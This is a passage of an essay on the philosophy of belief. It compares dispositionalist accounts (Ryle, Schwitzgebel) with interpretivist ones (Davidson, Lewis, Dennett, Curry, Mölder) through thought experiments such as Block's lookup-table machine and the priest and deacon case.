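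Schwitzgebel replaces the single disposition with a cluster. He begins with the stereotype of a thing, meaning the properties that people would associate with it. The stereotype of a tiger includes having four legs and stripes, but a white tiger with three legs is still a tiger. For Schwitzgebel, each belief has a stereotype made up of dispositions, and to believe something is to match its stereotype to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects. He divides the dispositions into three kinds, all of which Ryle's skater has. Behavioural dispositions lead to speech and movement, cognitive ones to further mental states, such as conclusions, and phenomenal ones to conscious experiences.

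| Kind of disposition | If this happens | She is apt to |
|---|---|---|
| **Behavioural** | a child heads for the middle of the pond | shout a warning |
| | she has to cross | keep to the edge |
| **Cognitive** | she remembers that there is a race at noon | conclude that it should not go ahead |
| | she wonders where to teach her son to skate | rule out the pond |
| **Phenomenal** | she hears a crack | feel afraid |
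| | a lorry drives across safely | feel astonished |

Someone can believe that the ice is thin while lacking some of the dispositions associated with that belief, and no single one is enough. Schwitzgebel argues that even silently assenting to a sentence isn't enough, because people sometimes feel assent to sentences they don't understand. Which dispositions matter most depends on why someone is asking about the belief. He imagines a child who has read that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure whether Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or American natives. It is natural to say that she believes what she read when predicting how she will do in a quiz on dates, but it may not be in a conversation about who the settlers were.

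Schwitzgebel defines belief only by its effects, while Lewis also includes its causes, which help to tell beliefs from desires. Schwitzgebel can leave out the causes because he isn't trying to avoid mental words. He freely mentions the skater's other beliefs and her wish to stay dry, so the circularity that defeated the behaviourists' definitions doesn't trouble him.

### Why a disposition is more than "if asked, she would say so"

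Philosophers have found several kinds of counterexample to the view that a disposition is equivalent to a plain conditional statement. On this view, salt is soluble if and only if it would dissolve if someone put it in water, and the skater believes that the ice is thin if and only if she would say so if someone asked.

A fragile glass in thick packing would not break if someone dropped it. It is still fragile, but the packing *masks* its fragility. In the same way, a gunman who orders Joe to keep quiet about his beer masks Joe's disposition to mention it.

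C. B. Martin described a trickier case, in which a device attached to a live wire cuts the current whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire is live now, but would not be if anyone tested it. Philosophers call such dispositions *finkish*, because testing for them removes them. Beliefs can be finkish too. A man who has been alone all day may believe that nobody has spoken to him, but if someone asks him whether anybody has, he will say yes, because the questioner just did.

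In these cases the person has the belief but the conditional is false. A conditional can also be true when the belief or disposition is absent. If Martin's device made a dead wire live at the last moment, the wire would pass the test although it is dead now. Similarly, the man who agrees about 627 after doing the sum gains the belief from the question meant to detect it. In other cases, called *mimics*, something other than the disposition produces the usual result. Hacker's cautious Russian would say that Stalin was benevolent if someone asked him, but out of fear, not belief.

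In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2012) therefore treats dispositions as generalisations about what would happen across a range of normal conditions. This raises the question of which conditions are normal. If any failure can be excused, no behaviour could count against a belief. Schwitzgebel considers the principle that a failure is excusable if it doesn't spread to other behaviour. If Joe is silent only because of the gunman, he will behave like any other believer once the gunman leaves. But if he understands a guest's question and sincerely answers that he has no beer, he probably also won't look in the fridge or be surprised when it is empty.

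This seems right, but Schwitzgebel concedes that it mostly restates what people mean by "other things being equal". People still have to judge how far a failure is likely to spread and how much it matters. He replies that the same is true of respectable scientific generalisations. For example, rivers erode the outer bank at a bend unless they are frozen or the bank can't erode, and nobody can list every exception in advance.

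### Believers who show nothing

Hilary Putnam's super-Spartans are a famous counterexample to behaviourism. They feel pain as much as anyone, but have trained themselves not to wince, groan or sweat. Putnam then imagined a world where people had done this for so long that they no longer even admitted to being in pain. If such a world is possible, he argued, the fact that someone is in pain doesn't entail anything about how they behave, or even how they would probably behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example for belief, in which a Muscovite in 1937 thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps that opinion to himself.

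One reply is that these people have masked dispositions. Sugar would still be soluble even if people sealed all of it in wax. Similarly, the super-Spartans are disposed to groan, but their determination not to shame themselves prevents it. This is a good reply, but a behaviourist can't make full use of it, because a desire masks the groan and he would have to use a mental word to say when the groan would come. A dispositionalist like Schwitzgebel can mention the desire. He can also point out that the Muscovite condemns the purges in silent speech and feels disgust when he reads the newspaper, so the Muscovite manifests many of the dispositions in the stereotype every day.

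Paralysis is harder to treat as a mask. A woman who lost all movement yesterday still believes that there is beer in her fridge. Even if she would fetch it after recovering, that does not mean she is disposed to fetch it now, any more than a glass melted into a lump is fragile because it would be if someone remade it. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined a purer case, the "weather watchers", who form opinions and wishes about the weather but are by nature unable to act on them, and so have no behavioural dispositions to mask. Schwitzgebel counts incapacity as an excuse here too, but his better reply is that the weather watchers still draw conclusions and feel surprise. If they did not even do that, he says, there would be no reason to think that they believed anything.

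### Behaviour without belief

A perfect actor presents the opposite problem. Suppose he plays a man who believes that there is beer in the fridge. An ordinary actor would eventually give himself away, for instance by going to the pub when he was thirsty, and those lapses are part of his behavioural dispositions. But an actor who would never drop the role has all the behavioural dispositions of a believer, so a behaviourist would have to say that he is one. Schwitzgebel can deny this because the actor will look surprised when he opens the fridge and finds no beer but won't feel surprised, and he tells himself all along that the fridge is empty.

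Ned Block imagined a machine to make a similar point about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints its next line. Nobody could build it, because if a person could make just 1,000 different remarks at each of twenty turns, its table of conversations would need 10⁶⁰ branches, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. But Block thought the machine was possible in principle, would converse as well as a person, and would have no intelligence of its own.

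If someone tells the machine that the beer has run out and then asks what to buy, it prints "beer" because a programmer entered that answer in its table. The objection that the machine hasn't inferred anything depends on how it produces its answers, which dispositionalists say is irrelevant. They could point out that it cannot go to the fridge, but a larger table could also cover camera images and the movements of a robot's limbs.

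Schwitzgebel's account also allows the reply that Block's machine has no beliefs because it has no feelings of surprise and no train of thought. But he imagines aliens from Beta Hydri who trade gold for molybdenum, take pleasure in a good bargain and picture the praise they will get at home, and he thinks they value molybdenum over gold even if they are solid balsa wood inside. By the same reasoning, a machine with a stored table could have beliefs if it also had the right experiences. Schwitzgebel can therefore deny that Block's machine believes anything only if he assumes that it has no inner life, and its answers do not show whether it has one.

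### Saying one thing and doing another

In the cases so far, it is fairly clear whether the person has the belief, but Schwitzgebel thinks dispositionalism is most useful when this is unclear. One of his examples is Geraldine, whose teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to her friends and defends him to her husband. But she is afraid and suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. At the moment she is busy with a client's account and isn't thinking about Adam.

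Geraldine is quite confident in some situations that Adam smokes and quite confident in others that he doesn't, so it would be wrong to say that she is 60 per cent confident that he does. She has both sets of dispositions while she works on the account. Schwitzgebel concludes that she is between believing that he smokes and not believing it. In his view, once an observer has described how she is disposed to react, there is no further question about what she really believes. He says the same about people who sincerely affirm that all races are equally intelligent but often react as if they were not.

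Delusions may be similar. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, but may go on living with the "impostor" and make little effort to find the missing person. *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals* (2013) applies Marcus's view to such cases and suggests asking whether the patient genuinely believes what she says, instead of asking whether delusions are beliefs.

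Representationalists take believing to require an inner representation with the right content. On their view, Geraldine may have two representations in separate stores, and different situations may call up different ones. Something like this probably does happen. Lewis once thought that a street and a nearby railway were parallel, although his beliefs about their directions implied that they were perpendicular. Separate stores would explain why Geraldine's reactions divide as they do, which a list of her dispositions does not. But a dispositionalist can accept this explanation, and it doesn't settle whether an observer should say that she believes her son smokes.

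Schwitzgebel also has a moral reason for giving conduct so much weight. If people's beliefs were whatever they sincerely endorsed, a man who treated women as stupid could comfort himself with his egalitarian opinions. Schwitzgebel presents this as a reason to use the word "believe" in a certain way. It would not persuade someone who thinks psychologists should discover what belief is, as chemists discovered what water is.

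### Can a disposition explain what it leads to?

The main objection to dispositionalism is that beliefs cause behaviour. A woman goes to the fridge because she believes there is beer in it. If her belief were just a tendency to go to the fridge, this would amount to saying that she goes because she tends to.

Part of the answer is that the belief is also a tendency to do many other things. Someone who explains a man's outburst by calling him hot-tempered tells the listener that it was not a freak event and that he will be slow to forgive. Likewise, the explanation of the woman's walk implies that she would have offered a guest a beer and that an empty shelf will surprise her. The explanation is again an inference-ticket in Ryle's sense, and it is informative even if it mentions no inner cause.

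Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that this is not enough, because a person can have a reason for doing something and yet do it for a different reason. Suppose the woman also believed that her flatmate was in the kitchen and wanted to talk to him. Both beliefs fit her walk into a pattern, so the pattern alone can't make it true that she went for the beer. For Davidson, it is true if that reason, and not the other, was connected to the cause of her going.

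The Rylean reply distinguishes two kinds of causation. In *Beliefs as inner causes* (2018), Devin Sanchez Curry takes the distinction from the philosopher Ned Hall. An event *depends* on something if it would not have happened without it, and something *produces* an event if it is a working part of the mechanism that brings the event about. For example, Curry's niece freely confesses to her mother because she believes that her mother loves her unconditionally. She would not have confessed without that belief, so the confession depends on it. Ryle could accept this, but he denied that people who give such explanations are claiming that the belief is part of some inner mechanism. Curry argues that neither Davidson's argument nor the psychological evidence shows that people are making that claim.

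Davidson was closer to Ryle than his followers often suppose. As Curry points out, he held that beliefs are dispositions and so could not strictly be producing causes. An explanation that mentions a belief gives a cause only if an event also occurred, such as noticing or remembering something. Similarly, a glass breaks because it is fragile, but also because a stone hit it.

Dependence does not quite settle the case of the two reasons. If either reason would have been enough, the woman would have gone to the kitchen without her belief about the beer, so her going does not depend on it. A Rylean can look instead at what would have made her turn back. Perhaps she would have done so if someone had called out that the beer was finished, but not if someone had told her that her flatmate was out. This will often show which reason she acted on, but it is less clear that it always will. A philosopher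 who thinks there must be an answer even when it doesn't has a reason to look for an inner cause.

For representationalists, the event that Davidson needed is the retrieval of a stored representation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, stores a representation of this fact and thinks no more about it. Days later, a video about molluscs that Kai is watching with their daughter calls up the representation, and Kai tells her about the snails. The same account explains how two beliefs can lead to a third, through a process that works on both representations. Representationalists add that Schwitzgebel's cognitive dispositions, such as a readiness to draw conclusions, must rest on some mechanism. They ask why, if that mechanism consists of representations, we shouldn't say that these are the beliefs.

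In reply, Schwitzgebel imagines a woman called Andi. A future brain scanner finds a sentence meaning "giraffes are born six feet tall" in her head, stored wherever beliefs are supposed to be. But Andi would say that newborn giraffes are about three feet tall, and she is astonished when a zookeeper corrects her. Schwitzgebel thinks most people would deny that she believes the stored sentence, and this seems right. Many representationalists would deny it too, because they require that a person be ready to use the representation in reasoning and action. The more readiness they require, the less they disagree with him. He accepts that representations may well explain why people have the dispositions they do. They still disagree over whether "belief" should name the dispositions or what underlies them, which Schwitzgebel regards as partly a choice about which use of the word is more helpful.

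Hacker has another argument, which works better against some dispositionalists than others. "I believe that it is raining, but it isn't" is close to a contradiction, while "I tend to act as if it were raining, but it isn't" only makes the listener curious. This is a good reason not to equate believing with a tendency to act. But "I am disposed to conclude that it is raining, to feel sure of it and to be astonished if I see a dry street, but it isn't raining" is nearly as strange as the first remark, because it describes how the speaker thinks and feels as well as what they do. A dispositionalist who includes dispositions to think and feel can still say that attributing a belief is attributing dispositions, but many of those dispositions are not dispositions to behave.

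## Whether beliefs depend on the observer's scheme

Dispositionalists naturally expect beliefs, like the solubility of salt, to exist whether or not anyone has the idea of them. Ryle's skater would keep to the edge of the pond even if nobody thought of anybody as a believer. Interpretivists hold that to believe something is to be correctly interpretable as believing it, so their account of belief has to mention an interpreter, or at least the principles a good interpreter would follow. Some interpretivists conclude that in a world without interpreters the skater would have her dispositions but no beliefs.

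Interpretivism differs from dispositionalism over what makes an attribution of belief true. A dispositionalist can explain this by describing the skater alone, while an interpretivist also has to say something about interpretation. Readers often take interpretivism for another kind of dispositionalism because neither view requires an observer to know what goes on inside anyone's head. Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett are the philosophers most often associated with interpretivism, and each gave the interpreter different principles.

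### Davidson: solving for belief and meaning together

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a speaker without a dictionary or prior knowledge of the speaker's beliefs. Suppose an interpreter notices that Kurt holds the sentence "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him, and not otherwise. He holds it true partly because of what it means in his language and partly because of what he believes about the weather. Knowing either the meaning or the belief would let her work out the other, but she starts with neither.

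Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that Kurt is mostly consistent and, by her own standards, mostly right, especially about things he is well placed to observe. Holding his beliefs steady in this way lets her form a theory of what his sentences mean, test it against other sentences he accepts, and then use it to find where he is mistaken.

Davidson gave an example in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). A ketch sails past, and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands. Your companion may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, it is more charitable and more plausible to suppose that he uses the word differently and has made no mistake about the boat.

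Davidson thought that interpretation required charity. If nobody could interpret a creature's sounds and movements as expressing largely true and consistent beliefs, he saw no reason to credit it with beliefs at all. Alex Byrne, in *Interpretivism* (1998), also attributes to Davidson the claim that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker believes. Byrne points out a difficulty with the method. The interpreter starts from which sentences the speaker holds true, but holding a sentence true is itself a mental state, so she begins with some facts of the kind she wants to discover.

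Schwitzgebel can match each of the skater's beliefs to its own stereotype separately. Davidson's interpreter can't treat beliefs separately, because if she changes her mind about what Kurt believes about the rain, she may have to reinterpret his words, and so the other beliefs he expresses with them. Davidson thought that a speaker's past matters as well as his dispositions. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), he imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating, by chance, a physical duplicate of him. The duplicate walks home, seems to recognise his friends and appears to write articles about interpretation. It has all of Davidson's dispositions, so a dispositionalist has no obvious reason to deny that it has thoughts. Davidson did deny it, because the duplicate has never met the friends it seems to recognise.

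### Lewis: from the physical facts to the beliefs

Lewis replied to Davidson's *Radical Interpretation* in a 1974 paper with the same title. He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a person called Karl, including his past and what goes on inside him, and has to work out what Karl believes and desires and what his words mean. Lewis proposed six principles to constrain the answer.

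| Principle | What it requires | What it helps to fix |
|---|---|---|
| **Charity** | Karl believes and wants what he ought to, given the life he has led | his beliefs and desires, from his evidence and upbringing |
| **Rationalisation** | his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | his beliefs and desires, from his behaviour |
| **Truthfulness** | he shares with other speakers a convention of being truthful in their language | what his sentences mean, from his beliefs and desires |
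| **Generativity** | a finite and fairly simple set of rules yields the meanings of all his sentences | what his sentences mean, by excluding contrived rules |
| **Manifestation** | his beliefs, put in his own language, normally show in what he is disposed to say | which sentences he accepts, from his speech |
| **Triangle** | his beliefs and desires are the same whether he states them in his language or we state them in ours | how the rest of the solution fits together |

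The man who leaves his umbrella by the door shows why Lewis needed charity as well as rationalisation. Rationalisation alone is consistent with two explanations, that he expects rain and wants to get wet, or that he expects sunshine and wants to stay dry. But if he has been looking at dark clouds all morning after a week of hot weather, he ought to expect rain and would understandably want to get wet, so charity favours the first explanation.

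Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires in this way before asking what Karl's sentences mean. Davidson's interpreter begins with the sentences that Kurt accepts, and Davidson denied that creatures without language have beliefs. Because Lewis's method does not begin with sentences, it could at least begin to work out the beliefs and desires of Sarah, the chimpanzee who chose photographs.

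Although Lewis writes about an interpreter, Byrne says that Lewis is certainly not an interpretivist. Lewis explained that his real question about Karl's beliefs was "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could find out about them. The interpreter only makes the question vivid, and one could drop her and keep the six principles. Karl would then have his beliefs even if nobody had ever interpreted anyone. Lewis isn't a dispositionalist either, because Charity takes account of the evidence Karl has met in the past, and Lewis took beliefs to be inner states that cause what Karl does.

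### Dennett: a stance and the patterns it picks out

Dennett's interpreter wants to predict behaviour. As Byrne describes it, someone facing a chess-playing computer can try to predict its moves from its physical make-up or its design, but such machines are far too complicated for either to be much use in practice. It is easier to adopt what Dennett called the intentional stance and treat the computer as an intelligent opponent. This means working out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then expecting it to act rationally. The player may then say that the computer thinks it should get its queen out early, even if no part of its program contains that instruction.

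By 1979, Dennett had made this into an account of belief. Anything whose behaviour the stance reliably predicts is a true believer, and it believes whatever the most predictive interpretation attributes to it. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he tried to explain why beliefs are more than a convenience for people making predictions. He printed six versions of a simple pattern of black and white bars, each with a different proportion of its dots scrambled at random. One can describe such an image by listing every dot, but if few dots are out of place, it is quicker to describe the bars and list the exceptions. Dennett counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody ever thinks of that description. Similarly, "she wants a beer and thinks there is some in the fridge" summarises movements that a physicist would have to describe one by one.

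On this test, a pattern can exist without an observer. But Dennett had also written, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), that the patterns are objective yet "made to order for our narcissistic concerns". Human behaviour contains countless patterns, and people single out the ones that matter to them. The later debate was mainly about whether this makes beliefs depend on people or only explains why people talk about beliefs.

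Of the three, Dennett is closest to dispositionalism, since the patterns he describes are in what a system does and would do. But he assigns all of a system's beliefs and desires together, using the best interpretation that assumes the system is rational, rather than starting with a list of dispositions for each belief. A given belief might therefore show itself in very unusual ways if attributing it improved the predictions as a whole. Schwitzgebel counts feelings and silent remarks directly, while Dennett counts them only as far as they help an observer predict what the system will do.

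### A disposition to attribute

Byrne states the idea that he finds in both Davidson and Dennett as a formula. Slightly reworded, it is:

> S believes that p if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter, if there were one, would be disposed to attribute to S the belief that p.

On Schwitzgebel's view, whether the skater believes that the ice is thin depends on what *she* is disposed to do, think and feel. The formula is also dispositional, but it mentions what an *interpreter* is disposed to judge about her. Philosophers call a property judgement-dependent if a suitable judge's judgements are guaranteed to match it and anyone can know this by reflecting on the concept. Byrne compares the formula with the view that something is morally good if and only if an ideally impartial observer would judge it good.

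An interpretivist theory must also need its interpreter. Suppose a philosopher claimed, implausibly, that believing that snow is white is just being disposed to produce the words "snow is white". They could add an interpreter who knows this definition and everything each person is disposed to say. She would always attribute the right beliefs, but only by applying the definition, so removing her would not change the theory. Byrne says this would not be interpretivism. His point gives a good test for telling interpretivism from dispositionalism. If the interpreter only reads beliefs off a person's dispositions by a rule that could be stated without her, the theory is dispositionalism.

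The formula does not define belief in other terms, since the interpreter's judgements are themselves beliefs. Byrne also denies that it explains what beliefs consist in. The formula implies only that a belief and the interpreter's judgement always go together, and neither has to be more basic than the other. A perfect thermometer would read twenty degrees if and only if the room were at twenty degrees, but the thermometer doesn't make the room warm. So even if the formula were true, it would not follow that there would be no beliefs without interpreters.

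### An interpreter who knows too little or too much

To use the formula, one has to say who the interpreter is. In *Folk Psychological Models and the Metaphysics of Belief* (2023), Krzysztof Posłajko sets out a dilemma that he traces to Byrne and Uriah Kriegel. If the interpreter is an ordinary person, the other person has whatever beliefs she is disposed to attribute, so she can never be wrong. A flatmate who thinks the woman went to the fridge for beer, when she wanted milk, would be right by definition. An ideal interpreter can correct the flatmate, but she may be so unlike any real observer that the theory no longer has much to do with how people interpret one another.

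Byrne's own objections show how hard it is to find a suitable ideal interpreter. He distinguishes two candidates. Dennett's interpreter, whom Byrne calls the Homely Interpreter, uses the same unstated methods as everybody else but never misapplies them or loses concentration. She might follow her subject with hidden cameras. Davidson's Radical Interpreter uses unfamiliar methods and more limited evidence, such as the fact that someone produced the words "es regnet" when it was raining.

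Some of Byrne's counterexamples to the Homely Interpreter resemble the masks and finks that cause problems for simple accounts of dispositions. He imagines a believer who gives off rays that confuse any nearby interpreter, masking the interpreter's disposition to attribute the right beliefs. He also imagines an extraordinarily perceptive man who believes, on excellent evidence, that nobody is watching him. If an interpreter began to watch him, he would notice and give up the belief. One could restrict the formula to people whom somebody is interpreting, but then it would not cover anyone else's beliefs.

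A more ordinary case is also a problem for both interpreters. You are walking in a forest and glimpse a rabbit in the long grass. You have seen plenty of rabbits, so you don't slow down or turn your head, and you have forgotten it by the end of the walk. For a moment, you believed there was a rabbit ahead. But you behaved just as you would have if you hadn't seen it, so an interpreter who knew only your behaviour would have no reason to attribute that belief to you.

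A dispositionalist can easily answer that if you had met a rabbit hunter a moment later, you would have told him. Byrne considers giving the interpreter this kind of information, but the interpreter would then need to know a vast number of facts about what people would do in situations that never arise, including many that nobody could learn by watching them. Neither an ordinary observer nor Davidson's visitor to a strange land knows such things. It also does not help to claim only that people have the beliefs the interpreter attributes to them, while allowing that she may miss others. A man who looks at a cup, says that it is there and reaches for it may secretly think that it is an illusion and want to hide his suspicion. She can rule this out only if she knows what he would do in other circumstances.

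Language is another obstacle, because the Homely Interpreter cannot understand a Chinese speaker by everyday methods unless she already knows Chinese. Davidson's interpreter could try to learn it from scratch, because Davidson thought that meaning must be publicly accessible. Byrne replies that even if observers can learn every language by watching some speaker of it, they may not be able to learn it from this particular speaker, who might hardly ever talk.

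Byrne thinks these objections together refute the formula. They don't show that beliefs go beyond a person's dispositions, and he says he isn't arguing that they do. The rabbit example suggests that the interpreter didn't know enough about the person's dispositions. But if she has to know all of them before her judgement can be trusted, it is less clear what that judgement adds.

### Fitting a model

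Curry proposed to avoid the dilemma by giving up judgement-dependence. In his version, observers have models of how someone who believed a given thing would tend to act, react, think and feel. Posłajko reports that in 2021 Curry defined having the belief as fitting such a model well enough, whether or not anyone judges the fit accurately.

This leaves room for mistakes. The flatmate may attribute a belief to the woman because she thinks the woman would be surprised to find no beer in the fridge. If the woman would not be surprised, and lacks the other reactions in the flatmate's model, the attribution is wrong by the flatmate's own standard. Posłajko accepts that this deals with the problem of error. But the flatmate still can't be wrong about what belief involves, however strange her model is. Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, is content to say that everyday beliefs depend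 on the messy and imperfect ways people actually model one another.

Observers' models can differ. In Curry's best-known example, a young priest and a middle-aged deacon know the same things about a parishioner but disagree about whether she believes that Jesus rose from the dead. To fill in the story, suppose that she says the creed with feeling every Sunday and takes comfort from it at funerals, but would hesitate if a friend asked her over coffee whether the tomb was empty. The priest might give more weight to how she lives, and the deacon to what she would say to the friend. Curry thinks that both may be right, because what the parishioner believes is an objective fact relative to each observer's model, and that fact can differ between the two models.

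Curry compares such cases to a photograph of a dress that spread across the internet in the 2010s. About 60 per cent of people see white and gold stripes, and about 30 per cent see blue and black. He thinks the image really is white and gold for some people and blue and black for others. Other interpretivists would not say this about belief. According to Curry, Dennett would allow that there may be no fact of the matter, while Davidson would deny that two observers who know all the same facts could rationally disagree.

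Curry also compares belief to nutrition. A peach is nutritious for humans but not for termites, and the reverse is true of wood. A peach's chemistry makes it nutritious only in relation to a digestive system that can use it. In the same way, he argues, a person's dispositions amount to a belief only in relation to somebody's model.

### From relative truth to dependence

Posłajko objected that this account of how people attribute beliefs doesn't show that observers' models make beliefs what they are. A philosopher could accept that people use models to attribute beliefs and still think that beliefs are sentences stored in the brain, which the models help people to guess at. Another could accept this and think that there are no beliefs, only a useful habit of talking as if there were.

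It also doesn't help to add that the truth of an attribution depends on a model. Posłajko's counterexample comes from the philosopher John MacFarlane, who has argued that the truth of statements about the future is relative to the context in which someone assesses them. One can accept this without thinking that those who assess such statements bring the future about. So even if the priest and the deacon both speak truly, each relative to his own model, it does not follow that their models help to create the parishioner's belief.

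Posłajko was not persuaded by the comparison with food either. Anyone who understands the word "nutritious" can see that nothing would be nutritious if no organism could take nourishment from anything. But it is not at all obvious that beliefs require people to attribute them, and many people, philosophers included, assume they don't. He asked Curry to say plainly whether beliefs could exist without interpreters, and how anyone could know. He suspected that dispositionalists could keep what was attractive in Curry's view without claiming that beliefs depend on interpreters.

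Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, answered that beliefs could not exist without interpreters, and that dispositionalists are already committed to this. Dispositionalists say that to believe something is to have the appropriate dispositions, so they must explain what makes a disposition appropriate. In an example from his earlier paper, Delia orders a coffee from Mo, the barista, and warns her three-year-old son Roger that it is very hot. All three believe that there is hot coffee in the mug. But only Mo is likely to feel proud that this French roast is at the right temperature, and only Roger is likely to conclude that every cup and glass in the café is full of scary hot coffee. Delia is disposed to blow on her coffee, and also to sneeze if she puts the mug down beside a vase of daisies. Dispositionalists have to explain why the blowing belongs to her belief and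 the sneezing doesn't, and why three such different sets of dispositions count as the same belief.

One answer is that a single kind of inner state produces all the right dispositions. Curry replies that believing would then just be having that state, and dispositionalism would become a theory about what is inside people. Another answer is that the dispositions serve a purpose evolution selected them for. He thinks this makes present beliefs depend on the distant past, which is no less mysterious than making them depend on observers, and he argues that anyone who accepts it should accept interpretivism too. The remaining answer is that the dispositions fit a model that people share, and Curry points out that Schwitzgebel's stereotypes are models of this kind. He concludes that if beliefs are only ways of matching a stereotype, they could not exist without people who have stereotypes.

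This raises a puzzle about the first observer, who seems to need beliefs about other people before anyone can have beliefs at all. Curry can avoid this circularity because he separates the beliefs that people attribute in everyday life from any inner states that psychologists might also call beliefs. The first observer needed some inner capacity to represent others, but not an everyday belief. Curry admits that he is assuming such a capacity can be about something, and he leaves it to others to explain how.

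Curry and Posłajko have since argued about whether beliefs, which both accept exist, should also be called real. In *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)* (2026), Curry compares beliefs to poisons, which share no chemical property but have similar effects on organisms. He imagines Alicja, who wins money by predicting how her friends Jan and Lena will bet, because she knows they think Poland will qualify for the World Cup. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism* (2026), Posłajko answers that beliefs are more like heads of state. Many heads of state exist, and it is often true to say that someone is one, but there is little of interest to say about all of them. Someone who believes the sea is cold may refuse to swim or may happily jump in, depending on what else they think and want.

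Alicja's success gives Curry less support than he needs. Her model explains why she bet as she did, but she won because Jan and Lena placed the bets they were disposed to place. A dispositionalist can give the same explanation. To show that Jan and Lena's beliefs depend on observers, Curry would have to show that without observers they might have had the same dispositions but no beliefs, and Alicja's winnings are not evidence for that.

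### Mölder's middle position

Bruno Mölder defends a weaker form of interpretivism than Curry's. In *Mind Re-ascribed* (2018), he distinguishes what something is from what it takes to have it. An account of what a house is, for example, doesn't explain the social and legal facts that make someone the owner of one. He offers interpretivism only as an account of what it takes to *have* a belief, so he doesn't have to say that people who understand the word "belief" know, even implicitly, that beliefs have anything to do with interpreters.

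Mölder answers that people have the beliefs that are canonically ascribable to them. A canonical ascription coherently combines the available information about a person's behaviour, surroundings, background and other mental states, and would need no revision if someone actually made it. Ordinary observers often fall short of this standard, so they can be wrong, but they can in principle meet it, whereas the judgements of an ideal interpreter are out of their reach. Mölder requires only that such an ascription be possible, so a person could have beliefs that nobody ever attributes to them. Curry, by contrast, requires that observers with suitable models exist or have existed.

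Posłajko doubted that a merely possible interpretation could make beliefs depend on interpretation in any interesting sense, and compared beliefs to boulders. Geologists call a rock a boulder if it is more than 25.6 centimetres across. The limit is arbitrary, but no one thinks that rocks of that size depend on geologists. In *Belief: Minimal Non-Realism and the Constitutive Role of Interpretation* (2026), Mölder replied that once people have agreed on the limit, they can identify boulders with a tape measure. Even after people agree on what "belief" means, however, they must interpret each case by fitting together many kinds of information, using a skill that nobody can reduce to rules. He argues that the interpreter therefore can't be removed from the account. He adds that having a belief is just being truly describable in a certain way, so it depends on interpretation only in a "lightweight"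 way.

In his 2026 reply, Posłajko asks whether this is a difference between boulders and beliefs or only between the ways people find out about them. A wine taster may take years to learn to recognise a corked wine and still be unable to explain how they do it, but the wine is corked because of a chemical in it. Observers' need for a skill they can't describe does not show that what they detect depends on the skill. Mölder would have to show that only good interpretation settles whether someone has a belief, but a dispositionalist will say that the person's dispositions settle it.

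### The premise that carries the dispute

Curry's argument against Posłajko has a simple structure:

1. The dispositions that make up a belief need have nothing inside the believer to unite them.
2. Only observers' models group them into a single belief.
3. Whatever only a model groups together could not exist without the model.
4. Beliefs therefore could not exist without observers' models.

Dispositionalists accept the first premise, or at least don't want to rely on denying it. The second is open to question, because Ryle's point about having to mention thin ice, or Marcus's phrase "act as if", might help distinguish Delia's blowing from her sneezing without mentioning a model. Curry answers that Marcus's definition is too imprecise to pick out particular dispositions or to explain how people with only some of them can share a belief, and he may be right.

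But even if he is, his conclusion depends on the third premise, and boulders are a counterexample to it. Only a human convention groups together rocks more than 25.6 centimetres across, yet there were boulders long before there were people. The convention determines which rocks the word "boulder" applies to, and the rocks were there already. A dispositionalist can say the same about stereotypes. The statement "To believe something is to match the stereotype for it" has two readings:

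- The skater believes that the ice is thin if she matches the stereotype that people *actually* have.
- The skater believes that the ice is thin if she matches a stereotype that somebody *in her own world* has.

Byrne makes a similar distinction about moral goodness. If the impartial observer is an idealised version of human beings as they actually are, the moral facts would have been the same even if people had made different moral judgements. On the first reading, a skater in a world without observers still believes that the ice is thin, because she has the dispositions that we associate with that belief. Only the second reading makes her belief depend on observers, and Schwitzgebel's definition does not require that reading.

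Curry considers a reply of this kind and rejects it. He says that people only fix what the word "fructose" refers to, because fructose is a natural kind, but that they supply the "metaphysical glue" that holds a belief together. Yet boulders aren't a natural kind either, and they don't need people to supply any glue. Curry also argues that there is no principled reason to *call* a set of dispositions a belief except in relation to a model. That may be true, but it explains why people use the word and doesn't settle whether what they call a belief could exist without them.

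Curry's comparisons have the same weakness. A peach in a world without animals would still be something a human could live on. If that is what "nutritious" means, the peach would be nutritious there, just as salt would be soluble in a world without water. Money, which he also mentions, is a better example for him. A banknote would not be money if nobody had ever accepted anything as payment, because whether something is money depends largely on what people accept. But the skater keeps to the edge of the pond whether or not anyone regards her as having beliefs. Some dispositions do depend on other people, as when a man sticks to an opinion because his friends expect it of him. In that case the observers have helped to cause his belief, as parents and teachers do, but causing a belief is different from being part of what the belief is.

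The case of the priest and the deacon is harder for a dispositionalist, because people may not share a single stereotype. Posłajko suggests that in such cases neither attribution is objectively true or false, and Schwitzgebel would probably say that the parishioner is in between believing and not believing. The two men may also mean slightly different things by "believes", as a geologist and a gardener might by "boulder", so that both are right and disagree less than they think. On any of these accounts, what the parishioner is disposed to say, do and feel is the same whoever describes her.

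## Different theories of mind that fit the same behaviour

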